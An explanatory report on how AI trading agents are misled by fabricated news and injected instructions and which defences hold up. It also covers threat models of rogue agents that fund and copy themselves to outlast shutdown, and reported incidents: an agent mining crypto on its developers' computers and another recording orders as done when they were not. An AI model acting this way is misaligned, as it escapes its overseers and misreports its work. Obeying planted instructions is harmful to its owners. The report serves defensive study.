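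Wang and Saxena also report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In April 2025, the Bank's financial policy committee had described how AI trading models might learn to exploit weaknesses in other firms' models and so amplify price moves. The committee also worried that a model might manipulate a market without anyone intending it to.

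FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, has told its members that existing rules apply whatever technology they use. Its 2026 oversight report listed agents that act without human approval, or beyond what the user intended, among the risks brokers should consider. The EU's securities regulator told investment firms in 2024 that their managers remain responsible for decisions made with AI. These statements concern firms' duties and give the owner of a misled agent no new claim for compensation. If an agent has no lawful owner, nobody can sue on its behalf.

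### Anonymous and foreign attackers

A penalty deters only if the attacker expects somebody to collect it. If an attacker gains G, pays F in total when caught, and has a probability p of being caught, the attack loses money on average when:

pF > G

In 2013, before the criminal case, Coscia and his firm settled with the CFTC, Britain's financial regulator and the exchange operator CME. They paid a total of about $4.5 million, including the $1.4 million they had gained. If the chance of being caught is above 31%, payments on that scale deter a trader who thinks only about money. At a 1% chance, the total payment would have to be at least 100 times the gain. Prison can make up some of the difference, but only for someone the police can arrest.

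The United States prosecuted Sarao even though he lived in Britain, but the process was slow. British police arrested him in April 2015, nearly five years after the Flash Crash, and Britain extradited him the following year. The American authorities ordered him to pay more than $38 million, although he had lost most of his money in bad investments. An attacker in a country that doesn't extradite people to the United States faces much less legal risk.

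The case of James Craig, a Scottish trader, is a reason not to rely too much on the profit motive. In 2013 he used Twitter accounts that imitated two well-known research firms to post false claims about two American companies. One company's shares fell 28% before Nasdaq halted trading, and the other's fell 16%. Craig made only about $100. The SEC and American prosecutors identified and charged him two years later. He took that legal risk for so little that he probably hadn't compared F with G.

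These cases include only people whom investigators identified, so they make enforcement look more effective than it is. Eisenberg identified himself in public, and Jakob had worked for the company that distributed his forgery. In crypto, victims as well as attackers can stay anonymous. FindLaw reports that two of the three alleged victims in the Peraire-Bueno case never came forward and remain unidentified. Owners of bots that carry out sandwich attacks have good reasons to avoid describing that trading in court.

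An attacker who wants to profit from misled stock-trading agents will usually need a brokerage account, and brokers have to verify their customers' identities. Trading on-chain from a new wallet leaves a public record, but no name is attached to it until the money reaches an exchange that checks identities. The law therefore gives the most protection to agents that trade shares of large listed companies and the least to agents that trade obscure tokens. The agents trading large listed companies are also the hardest to exploit at a profit.

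## Which defences work and what they cost

Legal penalties deter few anonymous attackers, so owners have to protect their agents themselves. Some defences are routine engineering, since a few lines of software can cap a loss regardless of the model's output. It is much harder to stop an agent from acting on false reports while still letting it act on true ones.

### Filters that read only the text

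Every filter of this kind is limited because, as Wang and Saxena point out, content alone can't separate true reports from fabricated ones. A short post saying that police have arrested the chief executive of Harbour Foods reads the same whether or not the arrest happened, so a filter blocks true and false posts like it at about the same rate. Careless forgeries like the Vinci release are easier to catch.

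A filter's value depends on how many true reports it blocks as well as how many false ones. Suppose true reports earn an agent $500 a year and false ones cost it $480. A filter that blocks half of each saves $240 but gives up $250 in earnings. One that blocks half of the false reports but only 5% of the true ones also saves $240 and gives up only $25.

Wang and Saxena want defences compared at a fixed false-positive rate, because two defences that stop the same share of attacks can block different amounts of genuine news. Their best design, a group of agents, let only about 10% of attacks succeed and did not appear to block any genuine news. A filter that blocked a fifth of genuine news to achieve the same success rate would be a poor substitute.

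Lu and Zhang tried a filter designed to detect machine-written text, which tends to be more predictable from word to word than journalists' prose. They set it to block 5% of genuine articles, and it removed every fabricated article that a model had written with ordinary settings. When they made the model's word choices more random, the filter caught only 31% of the fabricated articles. The fabricated articles that got through pushed 67% of forecasts across the 50% line, compared with 75% without the filter. The filter would presumably also block honest articles that a publisher had drafted with a language model.

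### Checking where a report came from

A company could digitally sign each announcement with a private key that only it holds, and anyone could check the signature. The agent would then act only on signed claims or on official filings, such as those in EDGAR, the SEC's public database. An agent with this rule would have ignored the Emulex forgery. It could still have believed a signed version of the false Hormuz claim, because a signature proves who made a claim, not that it is true.

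A publisher's name is much weaker evidence. Lu and Zhang restricted their forecasters to the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in their news collection, which completely removed the effect of fabricated articles from unknown websites without reducing accuracy. But when they relabelled the same articles with the names of permitted publishers, the full effect returned. Wang and Saxena point out that checking source labels would probably not have stopped any of the four hoaxes they replayed, since each came through a channel that looked legitimate.

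The main drawback of relying on signatures is delay. American companies generally have four business days to report a major event in a filing, and a genuine leak or rumour carries no company signature. Wang and Saxena add that signed news would need infrastructure that nobody has built yet. An agent that already trades on filings would lose little by accepting only signed information, but an agent that trades on rumours could no longer trade.

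### Asking for a second source

Corroboration works only if the second source could have disagreed with the first. Suppose one report in 20 is false. If a second outlet checks each report independently and makes the same mistake one time in 20, only one report in 400 is both false and confirmed. If the second outlet instead copies the first outlet 80% of the time, that rises to about one in 25. The tariff headline and the Papa John's rumour both spread by copying.

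Lu and Zhang tested a related defence in which the model makes one forecast from each article and one without any, then uses the median. With one planted article per question, 18% of the forecasts that could cross the 50% line did so, not much more than from chance variation alone. With five planted articles, which usually outnumbered the genuine ones, 52% crossed, compared with 74% without the defence. The method also made ordinary forecasts more accurate, so its main drawback is the extra model calls.

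Choosing articles more strictly did not help. One of Lu and Zhang's forecasters kept at most five highly relevant articles instead of ten. With five planted articles per question, it kept an average of 3.7 of them, because they fitted the question better than real news did. Planted articles shifted its forecasts slightly more than those of the less selective forecaster, although the two also had different prompts.

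### Limits that the model cannot overrule

Ordinary software can check each order between the model and the broker and block any that breaks a fixed rule. Regulators already require similar controls in conventional trading. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and the EU's RTS 6 requires algorithmic traders to have a way to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. A broker's credit limit wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from spending its owner's whole account on one stock because of a false story, since the owner can pay for the shares.

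Wang and Saxena's survey found no stop-loss or position limit outside the model in seven code releases, and no combination of provenance and corroboration in 15 papers. Some of the details are worse than the totals:

- In TradingAgents, the most popular design, the stop-loss is just a value that the model writes in its report.
- FinAgent's code includes a strategy with a stop-loss, but the program never uses it.
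- QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, and its code contains neither.

These are research prototypes, and a user who adds the missing part that sends orders could add limits too. The survey provides little information about what commercial products do.

Wang and Saxena also tested three controls in their simulated market. The first freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute, without asking the model. The second caps each agent's position and stops the agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. The third requires a second source before an agent acts on a headline. This table gives the average deepest fall with 400 agents that decide as DeepSeek did:

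| Controls | False headline | Large sale | Crash like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt and limits together | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

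The halt was the most useful single control. Checking a second source worked better against the false headline, but did nothing when the agents were reacting to prices. It also worked only if nearly all the agents did it. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. With only position and loss limits, the market still crashed in 6% of the headline runs, because the agents sold before they had lost anything.

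The simulation also suggests that a loss limit should halt an agent's trading rather than sell its shares. When Wang and Saxena used a stop-loss that sold at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each round of forced sales triggered the next. But the simulated share price had a fixed value to return to. An owner holding shares in a company heading for bankruptcy would be better off selling, and one $1,700 account can sell without moving the price. A stop-loss may therefore suit a single owner but still be dangerous when thousands of agents use it.

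Halts also interrupt normal trading. In a quiet simulated hour, 400 DeepSeek agents set off the halt 0.6 times on average, which stopped new orders for about six minutes. Gemini agents, which tend to buy after falls, set it off 2.4 times, or for about 24 minutes. A less sensitive trigger reduced the number of halts to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour, and the halt and limits still kept each shock close to the size it had without agents.

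Owners can't rely on the exchange to defend their agents. The trading pause for large American stocks did not start in any of the 300 simulated runs with a false headline and 200 or 400 agents. The pause is triggered when the price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents sold slowly enough that the average fell along with the price.

### A system built around hard limits

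*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes nine agents that managed a simulated $100,000 at live market prices for 102 trading days, from April to September 2026. A portfolio manager agent chose the positions, and ordinary code turned its choices into orders. The code blocked purchases that would put more than 20% of the account into one company or more than 40% into one sector. It also blocked borrowing, as well as any purchase after a 3% loss on the same day. The system could revise some of its own prompts, but not these rules.

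The researchers tested the rules without a language model by applying them to 50 random trading strategies on prices from 2015 to 2026. The median strategy's largest fall from its peak shrank from 37% to 28%, but its return relative to risk did not change. The rules limited losses but did not improve the choice of shares. A strategy that bought recent winners still lost 27% under the rules during a fall in semiconductor shares in 2026.

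The account earned 5.0%, while the trades its agents proposed would have earned 12.2% in a simulation, a difference of $7,200. The limits caused only part of this shortfall. Of the system's 492 orders, 180 expired or were cancelled, and some stop-losses sold shares on brief dips. On average, only 56% of the account was invested, compared with 79% in the simulation. Holding cash reduced returns because the market rose over these months, but it would probably have saved money in a falling market.

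Feng and colleagues also added hostile items to the recorded inputs from ten mornings. The portfolio manager followed none of them in 30 trials, even though the researchers placed them in its news section. Two of the three items were open commands, and the third promised a 300% gain and claimed that managers were switching off their stop-losses. The trials are good evidence that the portfolio manager resists crude attacks, but a sober report of an arrest would have been a harder test.

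Limits on transfers are simpler still. If software sends money only to addresses the owner has approved, neither a planted instruction nor a mistake like Lobstar Wilde's can send it to a stranger. This conclusion rests more on logic than on experiments with trading agents, but it holds as long as the agent can't edit the list. The owner also needs a list of assets the agent may buy, to prevent it from swapping its money for a worthless token. That second list would also exclude promising new tokens, which some owners hope to profit from.

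### Smaller trades and cautious settings

Wang and Saxena propose giving each claim a trust score from 0 to 1, based on the agent's own market data and on agreement among sources. The score limits the size of the trade. If an agent would normally buy $8,000 of shares and the claim scores 0.2, it may buy only $1,600, so a 2% loss is $32 instead of $160. The limit has to cover all unconfirmed claims about the company together. Otherwise, five false posts scoring 0.2 each would let the agent buy the full $8,000.

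Nobody has measured this defence on a trading agent. Wang and Saxena's attack success rate would make it look useless, because that metric counts a $1,600 purchase the same as an $8,000 one. A fair test would report gains and losses in dollars and include true stories, because a low score reduces the profit on a true story as much as it reduces the loss on a false one.

One experiment tested the effect of prompting the agent to be cautious, using ten false stories about each of five stocks. The stories changed 70% of decisions under an aggressive setting, 55% under a medium one and 28% under a cautious one. The cautious setting reduced the rate to zero for Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which the agent had not planned to buy, but the rate was 70% for Amazon and Tesla, which it had planned to buy. For Tesla, this was higher than under the aggressive setting. Changing a prompt costs nothing,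 but a cautious agent may also pass up good trades, and the experiment didn't measure how much profit that would lose.

### Several agents instead of one

Wang and Saxena gave the same false information to four arrangements of agents, using eight stocks and one text for each of five types of false information. The second column below compares each decision with what a single agent would have done without the attack. The third compares it with what the same group would have done without the attack, so that a group gets no credit for trading less in general.

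| Arrangement | Decisions changed | Compared with its own normal decision |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75% | 75% |
| Chain: news analyst, risk evaluator, trader | 28% | 31% |
| Three analysts, an aggregator, then a trader | 9% | 10% |
| Three analysts who debate, then a trader | 74% | 84% |

The false story remained somewhere in the agents' reports in every run of all three group designs, but the designs differed in what the trader received. An aggregator with one alarming report and two ordinary ones tended to write a hedged summary, and the trader then did nothing. In the chain, the risk evaluator added similar doubts. In the debate, the analysts read one another's views over two rounds and repeated the story until they seemed to agree. The trader then acted on what looked like the opinion of three analysts.

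The 9% is incomplete because Wang and Saxena measured false positives only on ordinary days, when just one stock in eight led to a trade anyway. They did not test the group on a true report of an arrest. By their own argument about filters, the aggregator can't tell such a report from a false one by its text, so it would probably hedge on both. Much of the design's resistance may therefore come from ignoring dramatic news in general.

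Na and colleagues found no arrangement that was safest in every case. Their groups had three analysts, who covered prices, social media and news. The researchers tested the groups on four large American stocks and bitcoin over 61 trading days in early 2026. The table shows how often fabricated news changed a decision to the one the attacker wanted when it made up a tenth of the articles.

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1, to sell | GPT-4.1, to buy | Qwen3, to sell | Qwen3, to buy |
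|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| Analysts revise their reports, then one agent decides | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| One agent decides from three reports | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

The last row most resembles Wang and Saxena's best design, yet its results range from 5.6% to 66.7%. The figures for Qwen3 purchases are the least reliable, because that model's decision on most days was already to buy, which left only 45 to 106 decisions to change.

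Voting stopped nearly all the attacks meant to make GPT-4.1 sell, because the honest analysts rarely favoured selling. It worked badly against attacks meant to cause a purchase. On 44.6% of the relevant days, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying, so one misled vote was enough for the attack to succeed. Feeding false news to two of the three analysts raised the success rate from 44.2% to 68.7%. Still, every group did better than a single agent. Across three kinds of attack meant to cause a purchase, 70% succeeded against a single GPT-4.1 agent and 29% to 48% against the groups.

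These defences matter little if an attacker controls the agent that decides last. In Na and colleagues' larger team, overriding the risk manager's controls produced the attacker's decision on 95.5% of days when the target was a sale and 98.9% when it was a purchase. Attacks on the trader, one step earlier, succeeded only 18.0% and 13.8% of the time, perhaps because an honest risk manager caught some of them. The attacks differed as well as the roles, so these results don't establish which role is weakest. They do suggest using ordinary software for the final check, as Feng and colleagues did, because planted text can't make it waive a limit.

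Sua and colleagues measured returns instead of changed decisions. In their test on Apple shares in November 2021, hostile posts made up as much as 75% of the social media posts the agents read. At that level, the attack lowered the month's return by these amounts:

- 5.4 percentage points for a single agent
- 4.4 points for three analysts and one coordinator
- 1.4 points with two ordinary coordinators whose views a third merged
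- 1.3 points with separate coordinators for reasons to buy and reasons to sell
- 0.8 points with three overlapping coordinators and a final one

Having one coordinator look for reasons to buy and the other for reasons to sell helped more clearly at lower levels of attack. With 45% hostile posts, that design lost 0.1 points, compared with 2.2 for two ordinary coordinators. Unlike Wang and Saxena's debaters, the two specialists don't try to reach agreement, which may explain why this design helped when debate didn't.

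Apple's shares rose by roughly 10% that month, so an agent that believed bad news lost money, and any design that kept looking for reasons to buy had an advantage. A month of falling prices might have reversed the ranking. When the researchers repeated the test with a small Qwen model, the two specialised designs again lost the least. At the heaviest level of attack, however, a single coordinator did worse than a single agent.

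Groups are also slow. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents in its fastest configuration, and it took more than four minutes to make one decision.

### Making the agent harder to predict

Defences against false news do nothing about a rival who has worked out the agent's next order. Here the evidence is thinner:

| Defence | Support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Simulation, for agents that sell together | Some orders arrive late |
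| Splitting orders | Simulation, for agents that sell together | Slower trading |
| Limit orders | Theory | The order may never fill |
| Liquid markets | Theory and simulation | Probably less edge to find |
| Private positions | Theory, with mixed evidence from people | No benefit from sunshine trading |
| Declining weak trades | Theory | Some missed profits |

The simulations tested whether agents would crash a market by selling at the same time, and included no rival trying to predict one agent's orders. Irregular timing should help against such a rival, because anyone who buys before the agent must hold the shares for longer and risk an unrelated price move. Giving the simulated agents holdings of different sizes did not help, and 200 of them now crashed the market in every run. Random changes in order size could even be harmful, because in Kyle's model uninformed traders lose more when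 the amounts they trade vary more. An owner who wants to hide an order would therefore do better to vary its timing than its total size.

A limit order also caps how much an attacker can take. In the earlier options example, a limit of $1.22 per share would have cut the agent's $200 overpayment to at most $20. The drawback is adverse selection. A waiting buy order is most likely to fill when somebody with bad news wants to sell, and if good news arrives first, the price rises and the order doesn't fill.

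Keeping positions private is most protective for a large holding in an obscure asset, but it is hard on a public blockchain. Privacy may be unnecessary or even harmful for predictable trades in a liquid market, as the oil fund's experience suggests.

The simplest defence is not to trade. The agent that was right 55% of the time in Glosten and Milgrom's market should have stayed out. But an agent needs to know its own accuracy to make that decision, and in Alpha Arena the models' stated confidence had no apparent connection with their results. Feng and colleagues' results indirectly support trading less. Given the same raw data on 20 mornings, a single model chose more companies and changed its choices more often than their nine agents did. Its choices fell 1.35 percentage points behind the market over five days, whereas the group's showed no clear loss. The two also differed in other ways,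 so the extra trading may not have caused the loss.

### What waiting costs

Position limits and loss limits take almost no time to apply. Checking where information came from, corroborating it and using groups of agents all delay the order, and Wang and Saxena estimate that a trading edge from news lasts seconds to minutes.

Suppose good news about Harbour Foods will raise its shares by 2% if it is true, and half of the remaining rise disappears every two minutes as others buy. An agent has $8,000 to invest, and the spread costs it $6.40. If the agent takes four minutes to decide, $40 of the original $160 gain is left. If the story is false, the price falls back and the agent loses the $120 rise it has paid for. With nine stories in ten true, it earns on average:

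0.9 × $40 − 0.1 × $120 − $6.40 = $17.60

Confirmation takes ten minutes. By then only $5 of the rise remains, which is less than the spread, so waiting removes the edge. If the agent trades without confirmation, it loses money on average when more than 21% of the stories are false, and an attacker might be able to push the share that high. Better checking can't solve this problem, so the owner would need a faster agent or a different strategy.

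Now suppose a second agent trades on slower news, such as a company's plan to open more factories. It expects a true report to raise the shares by 3%, or $240, in even steps over 60 trading days. Waiting a day for confirmation costs it $4. If one report in ten is false and would lose it $160, the averages are:

- trading at once: 0.9 × $240 − 0.1 × $160 − $6.40 = $193.60
- waiting a day: 0.9 × ($240 − $4 − $6.40) = $206.64

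Waiting a day saves more money than it loses if more than about 2.3% of reports are false, assuming a day is long enough to expose every false one. All ten of the false reports compared earlier were corrected within the day, but a false report about a small company might not be. If the agent instead waits for a second outlet to confirm each report, it will also miss true stories about small companies that no other outlet covers.

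## Agents that trade without an owner or legal protection

A rogue agent is an AI system that runs and trades for itself, with no lawful owner or operator responsible for it. An ordinary owner can add money after a loss, correct a bad setting or call the police. A rogue agent that had to pay for its own computing by trading would have no such help, so it might be an ideal target for exploitation. There are reasonable objections to this argument, but much of the debate is conjecture because nobody has such an agent to test.

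### What it would have to earn

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, study AI systems that could keep themselves running without human help. Such an agent pays its own way when:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The costs come from running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts.

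Qu and colleagues cite one developer's figure of about $1 an hour to run its model. An agent running nonstop at that price would spend $8,760 a year, and would need about $175,000 of capital to cover that with a 5% annual edge. If it ran for 15 minutes a day, the model would cost $91 a year. A $10-a-month server would bring the total to $211, which the same edge would cover with about $4,200 of capital.

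The formula leaves out theft and losses to better-informed traders. Qu and colleagues mostly discuss the harm such an agent might do to other people, for example through phishing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on a 2024 threat model from the evaluation group METR, lists making money as part of what an AI would have to do to copy itself and survive without human help. It too treats the agent as a threat rather than a victim. The argument that the agent would be easy to exploit is therefore mostly a reconstruction.

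Stealing all of the agent's money would stop it at once, because it couldn't pay for the next day's computing. A partial theft would be less serious. If the $4,200 agent lost half its money but kept earning 5%, it could pay its bills for about 14 more years.

### Why it might be an ideal mark

A rogue agent can't sue anyone because, as Qu and colleagues note, no legal system treats AI software as an independent legal actor. They discuss a limited legal status under which people could sue an agent, fine it or require it to carry insurance. This status would help the agent's victims more than the agent. The agent could report a fraud anonymously, but proving its loss would reveal its wallet, and a court might then freeze the money.

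In crypto, an agent without an owner or legal protection is only slightly worse off than many human traders, who seldom recover stolen funds either. Most of the money stolen from Grok's wallet was returned, by one account because people who held the same token had identified the thief. An agent without such a community couldn't expect to get its money back this way.

Without identity documents, a rogue agent also can't open an ordinary brokerage account, so Qu and colleagues expect it to depend on cryptocurrency. Manipulation happens in crypto markets, as the Polymarket contracts showed, but no published study seems to compare how often it happens at venues that check identity and at venues that don't. The agent could pay a person to open an account for it, since at least one website already lets agents hire people, but that person could keep the money.

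The agent might also lack good information. Data vendors usually want a contract with a named customer, so the agent would probably rely on free sources, including public posts, which are the easiest to fake. Official company filings are also free, but they offer little help to an agent that can trade only tokens.

### Copies that anyone can study

A company that sells access to its model can cut off a rogue agent when it notices one. The agent therefore has a reason to use a model whose weights, the numbers that define it, are public. Rivals can then download the same model and test it in private.

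Suppose one version in 200 of a false story would make the agent buy. An attacker without a copy of the agent would have to publish about 200 versions, on average, to find it, while one with a copy could test versions privately and publish only the one that worked. Liu and colleagues' attack on FinBERT, for example, rarely worked without access to the model's internals.

The danger that a rival could exploit a trading agent by studying a copy offline remains conjecture, as there is no public record of anyone doing so. The rival would also need a good guess at the agent's prompt, memory and current holdings. In Alpha Arena, small changes to a prompt altered the models' behaviour. Qu and colleagues note that some services sell access to models for cryptocurrency, so a rogue agent might rent a private model until the provider noticed. Rivals could send questions to the same model but couldn't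 examine its weights.

Making copies of itself would protect the agent from some dangers. Qu and colleagues argue that a family of copies can survive if new ones start faster than people shut down the old ones. But the copies would have the same model and the same weaknesses. If each of ten copies has a 5% chance a year of losing everything, and the losses are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is about one in ten trillion, but it rises to 5% if a single planted instruction works on all of them.

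A shared wallet would have a similar effect, because one theft could empty it. Qu and colleagues think designs with a shared wallet are likely to appear early, since they let the developer collect some of the profit.

### A shop whose customers tried to cheat it

The closest evidence comes from lawful agents that ran businesses while people tried to take advantage of them. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Employees persuaded it to give them discount codes and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also failed to act on an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

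The shop lost money, and the agent didn't reliably learn from its losses. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but started offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and its prompt told it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

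Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled. The chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the chief executive, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

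Customers could still fool the improved agents, and one attempt closely resembled a trade. An engineer asked to fix the January price of onions in advance. The agents were ready to agree on 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price was higher in January and the engineer paying it if the price was lower. If the market price had been $0.80, the shop would have owed $60. Anyone who knew more about onions than the agents could have accepted such an offer only when the price was too low, which is ordinary adverse selection. The agents cancelled the plan after another employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures, but a rogue agent would have no colleague to warn it.

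Outsiders exploited the shopkeeper even more successfully. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test it in their newsroom, the reporters talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the business finished more than $1,000 in the red.

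These results probably make agents look weaker than they need to be. Anthropic had added no new defences against manipulation, and it suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the models to be helpful. But people supplied the better tools and rules that made the shop profitable, and the agents still needed a lot of human support.

Anthropic's partner in the experiment, Andon Labs, has since put an agent called Luna in charge of a real shop in San Francisco. The company's co-founder says that Luna understands its finances better than the earlier agents did. But in September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. That sounds more like ordinary business failure than exploitation, but an agent with bills to pay would run out of money in both cases.

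Another Andon Labs agent handled orders for a conference. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once, and that it recorded items as obtained when it hadn't obtained them. An attacker might be able to cause similar confusion, though nobody was trying to in this case.

### Agents that shop and haggle

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested buyers' agents in a simulated market. These agents ordered meals or hired contractors through agents that represented businesses. Some businesses tried to win orders with invented awards, false reviews, scare stories about competitors, or injected instructions.

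Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. GPT-4o and two small models with public weights, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse, and injected instructions often led them to send every payment to the dishonest business. The two small models also paid more to businesses with invented awards or false popularity claims. A rogue agent that can afford only a small public model could be exploited in the same ways. The best public models of late 2026 are far stronger, and Bansal and colleagues' tests can't show how well they would resist.

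Every model, even those that resisted lies, favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 always did so in some tests. A seller could therefore profit without lying by answering quickly with a high price. An exchange's order book ranks offers by price, so this bias should matter less there than when an agent asks several dealers for quotes.

Sonnet 4.5's near-immunity is hard to reconcile with the results of Project Vend, whose second phase partly used the same model. The most likely explanation is that the dishonest businesses in Microsoft's market used fixed texts, while Anthropic's employees could improvise and return the next day with a new story. Criminals who wanted an agent's money would behave more like the employees.

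A weaker model can also lose money in a friendly market. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents for 69 employees negotiated over the employees' own belongings. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran parallel versions in which some people had the strong model Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. An agent that bought and resold an item would therefore be about $5 worse off using Haiku than using Opus, a large difference given the average price of $20. The employees with Haiku didn't notice their disadvantage, and telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

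### How well the replies hold up

An anonymous agent is one account among many, so a rival may never identify it. Anonymity should help against an attack designed for one victim, but a false post affects whoever reads it. Similarly, nobody had to single out the retail traders who lost money in Polymarket's suspicious bitcoin contracts. A rival can also study an account's habits over time on a public blockchain without knowing who or what controls it.

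An agent can defend itself better by trading rarely. This lowers its computing costs and gives it fewer chances to lose money, and Qu and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field or from time to time. No experiment has tested whether an agent that must pay its own bills would hold back from trading. Irregular timing should also make the agent harder to predict, although this is conjecture.

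Project Vend is evidence that agents do not learn from their losses unaided, at least with models from 2025. Qu and colleagues add that agents that modify themselves can lose abilities they already had. A population of agents might still improve even if individual agents don't. *The AI Risk Spectrum* suggests that copies that make money more efficiently would replace the others. This is conjecture, and it requires some copies to survive long enough to be copied again.

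Other kinds of work might pay better than trading. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Running nonstop for a week at $1 an hour would cost $168. The report is a single claim on LinkedIn, and the website the agent used could have closed its account. In a 2025 test of freelance projects, even leading agents completed only about 2.5% to a professional standard. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so this figure probably understates what they could earn now. Fraud might pay too, and Qu and colleagues worry that an agent rewarded for income would drift towards it.

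There is good evidence that more capable models detect more attempts to trick them. Sonnet 4.5 resisted tricks that fooled weaker models, and Opus got better prices than Haiku. But GPT-5 sometimes believed fabricated news that GPT-4o rejected, and Wang and Saxena cite tests in which injected instructions still worked on newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The idea that a rogue agent would exploit its rivals also depends on it having a better model than they do. A lawful firm can buy access to the best model on sale, while a rogue agent may be limited to models it can download or rent anonymously.

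Lawful crypto traders face many of the same hazards, and some make money. Market makers gained about $2.5 million in the bitcoin contracts that Dai and colleagues studied, and two of the six models in Alpha Arena made a profit. These results show that profit is possible, but not that a slow agent with little capital would make one. A person who loses the money in a trading account can also refill it from a salary and try again.

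### Whether any agent lives this way

No public evidence shows a rogue agent covering its costs with trading income. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues noted the "current absence" of fully self-sovereign agents. They found that most partly independent agents depended on issuing meme coins, which are tokens whose value comes from popularity. The best-known example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own crypto wallet. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) reports that Truth Terminal's holding of one such coin rose to over $1 million because the chatbot promoted the coin, so its wealth didn't come from skilful trading.

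An agent that owns a wallet still depends on its operators. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that they can shut down the model or the servers the agent runs on.

An agent called ROME came closer to raising money without permission. According to an opinion piece in SC Media, it started mining cryptocurrency on its developers' computers during training. The writer interprets this as an attempt to get more computing power and capital. Mining earns coins for doing calculations and doesn't involve a counterparty.

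A rogue agent that earned enough to cover its costs would have good reason to hide, and its wallet would look like anyone else's. Yu and colleagues could trace only a few agents' trades, even among crypto projects that advertised their use of AI. A small agent that didn't advertise itself could go unnoticed for a long time, whether it was making money or slowly losing it.
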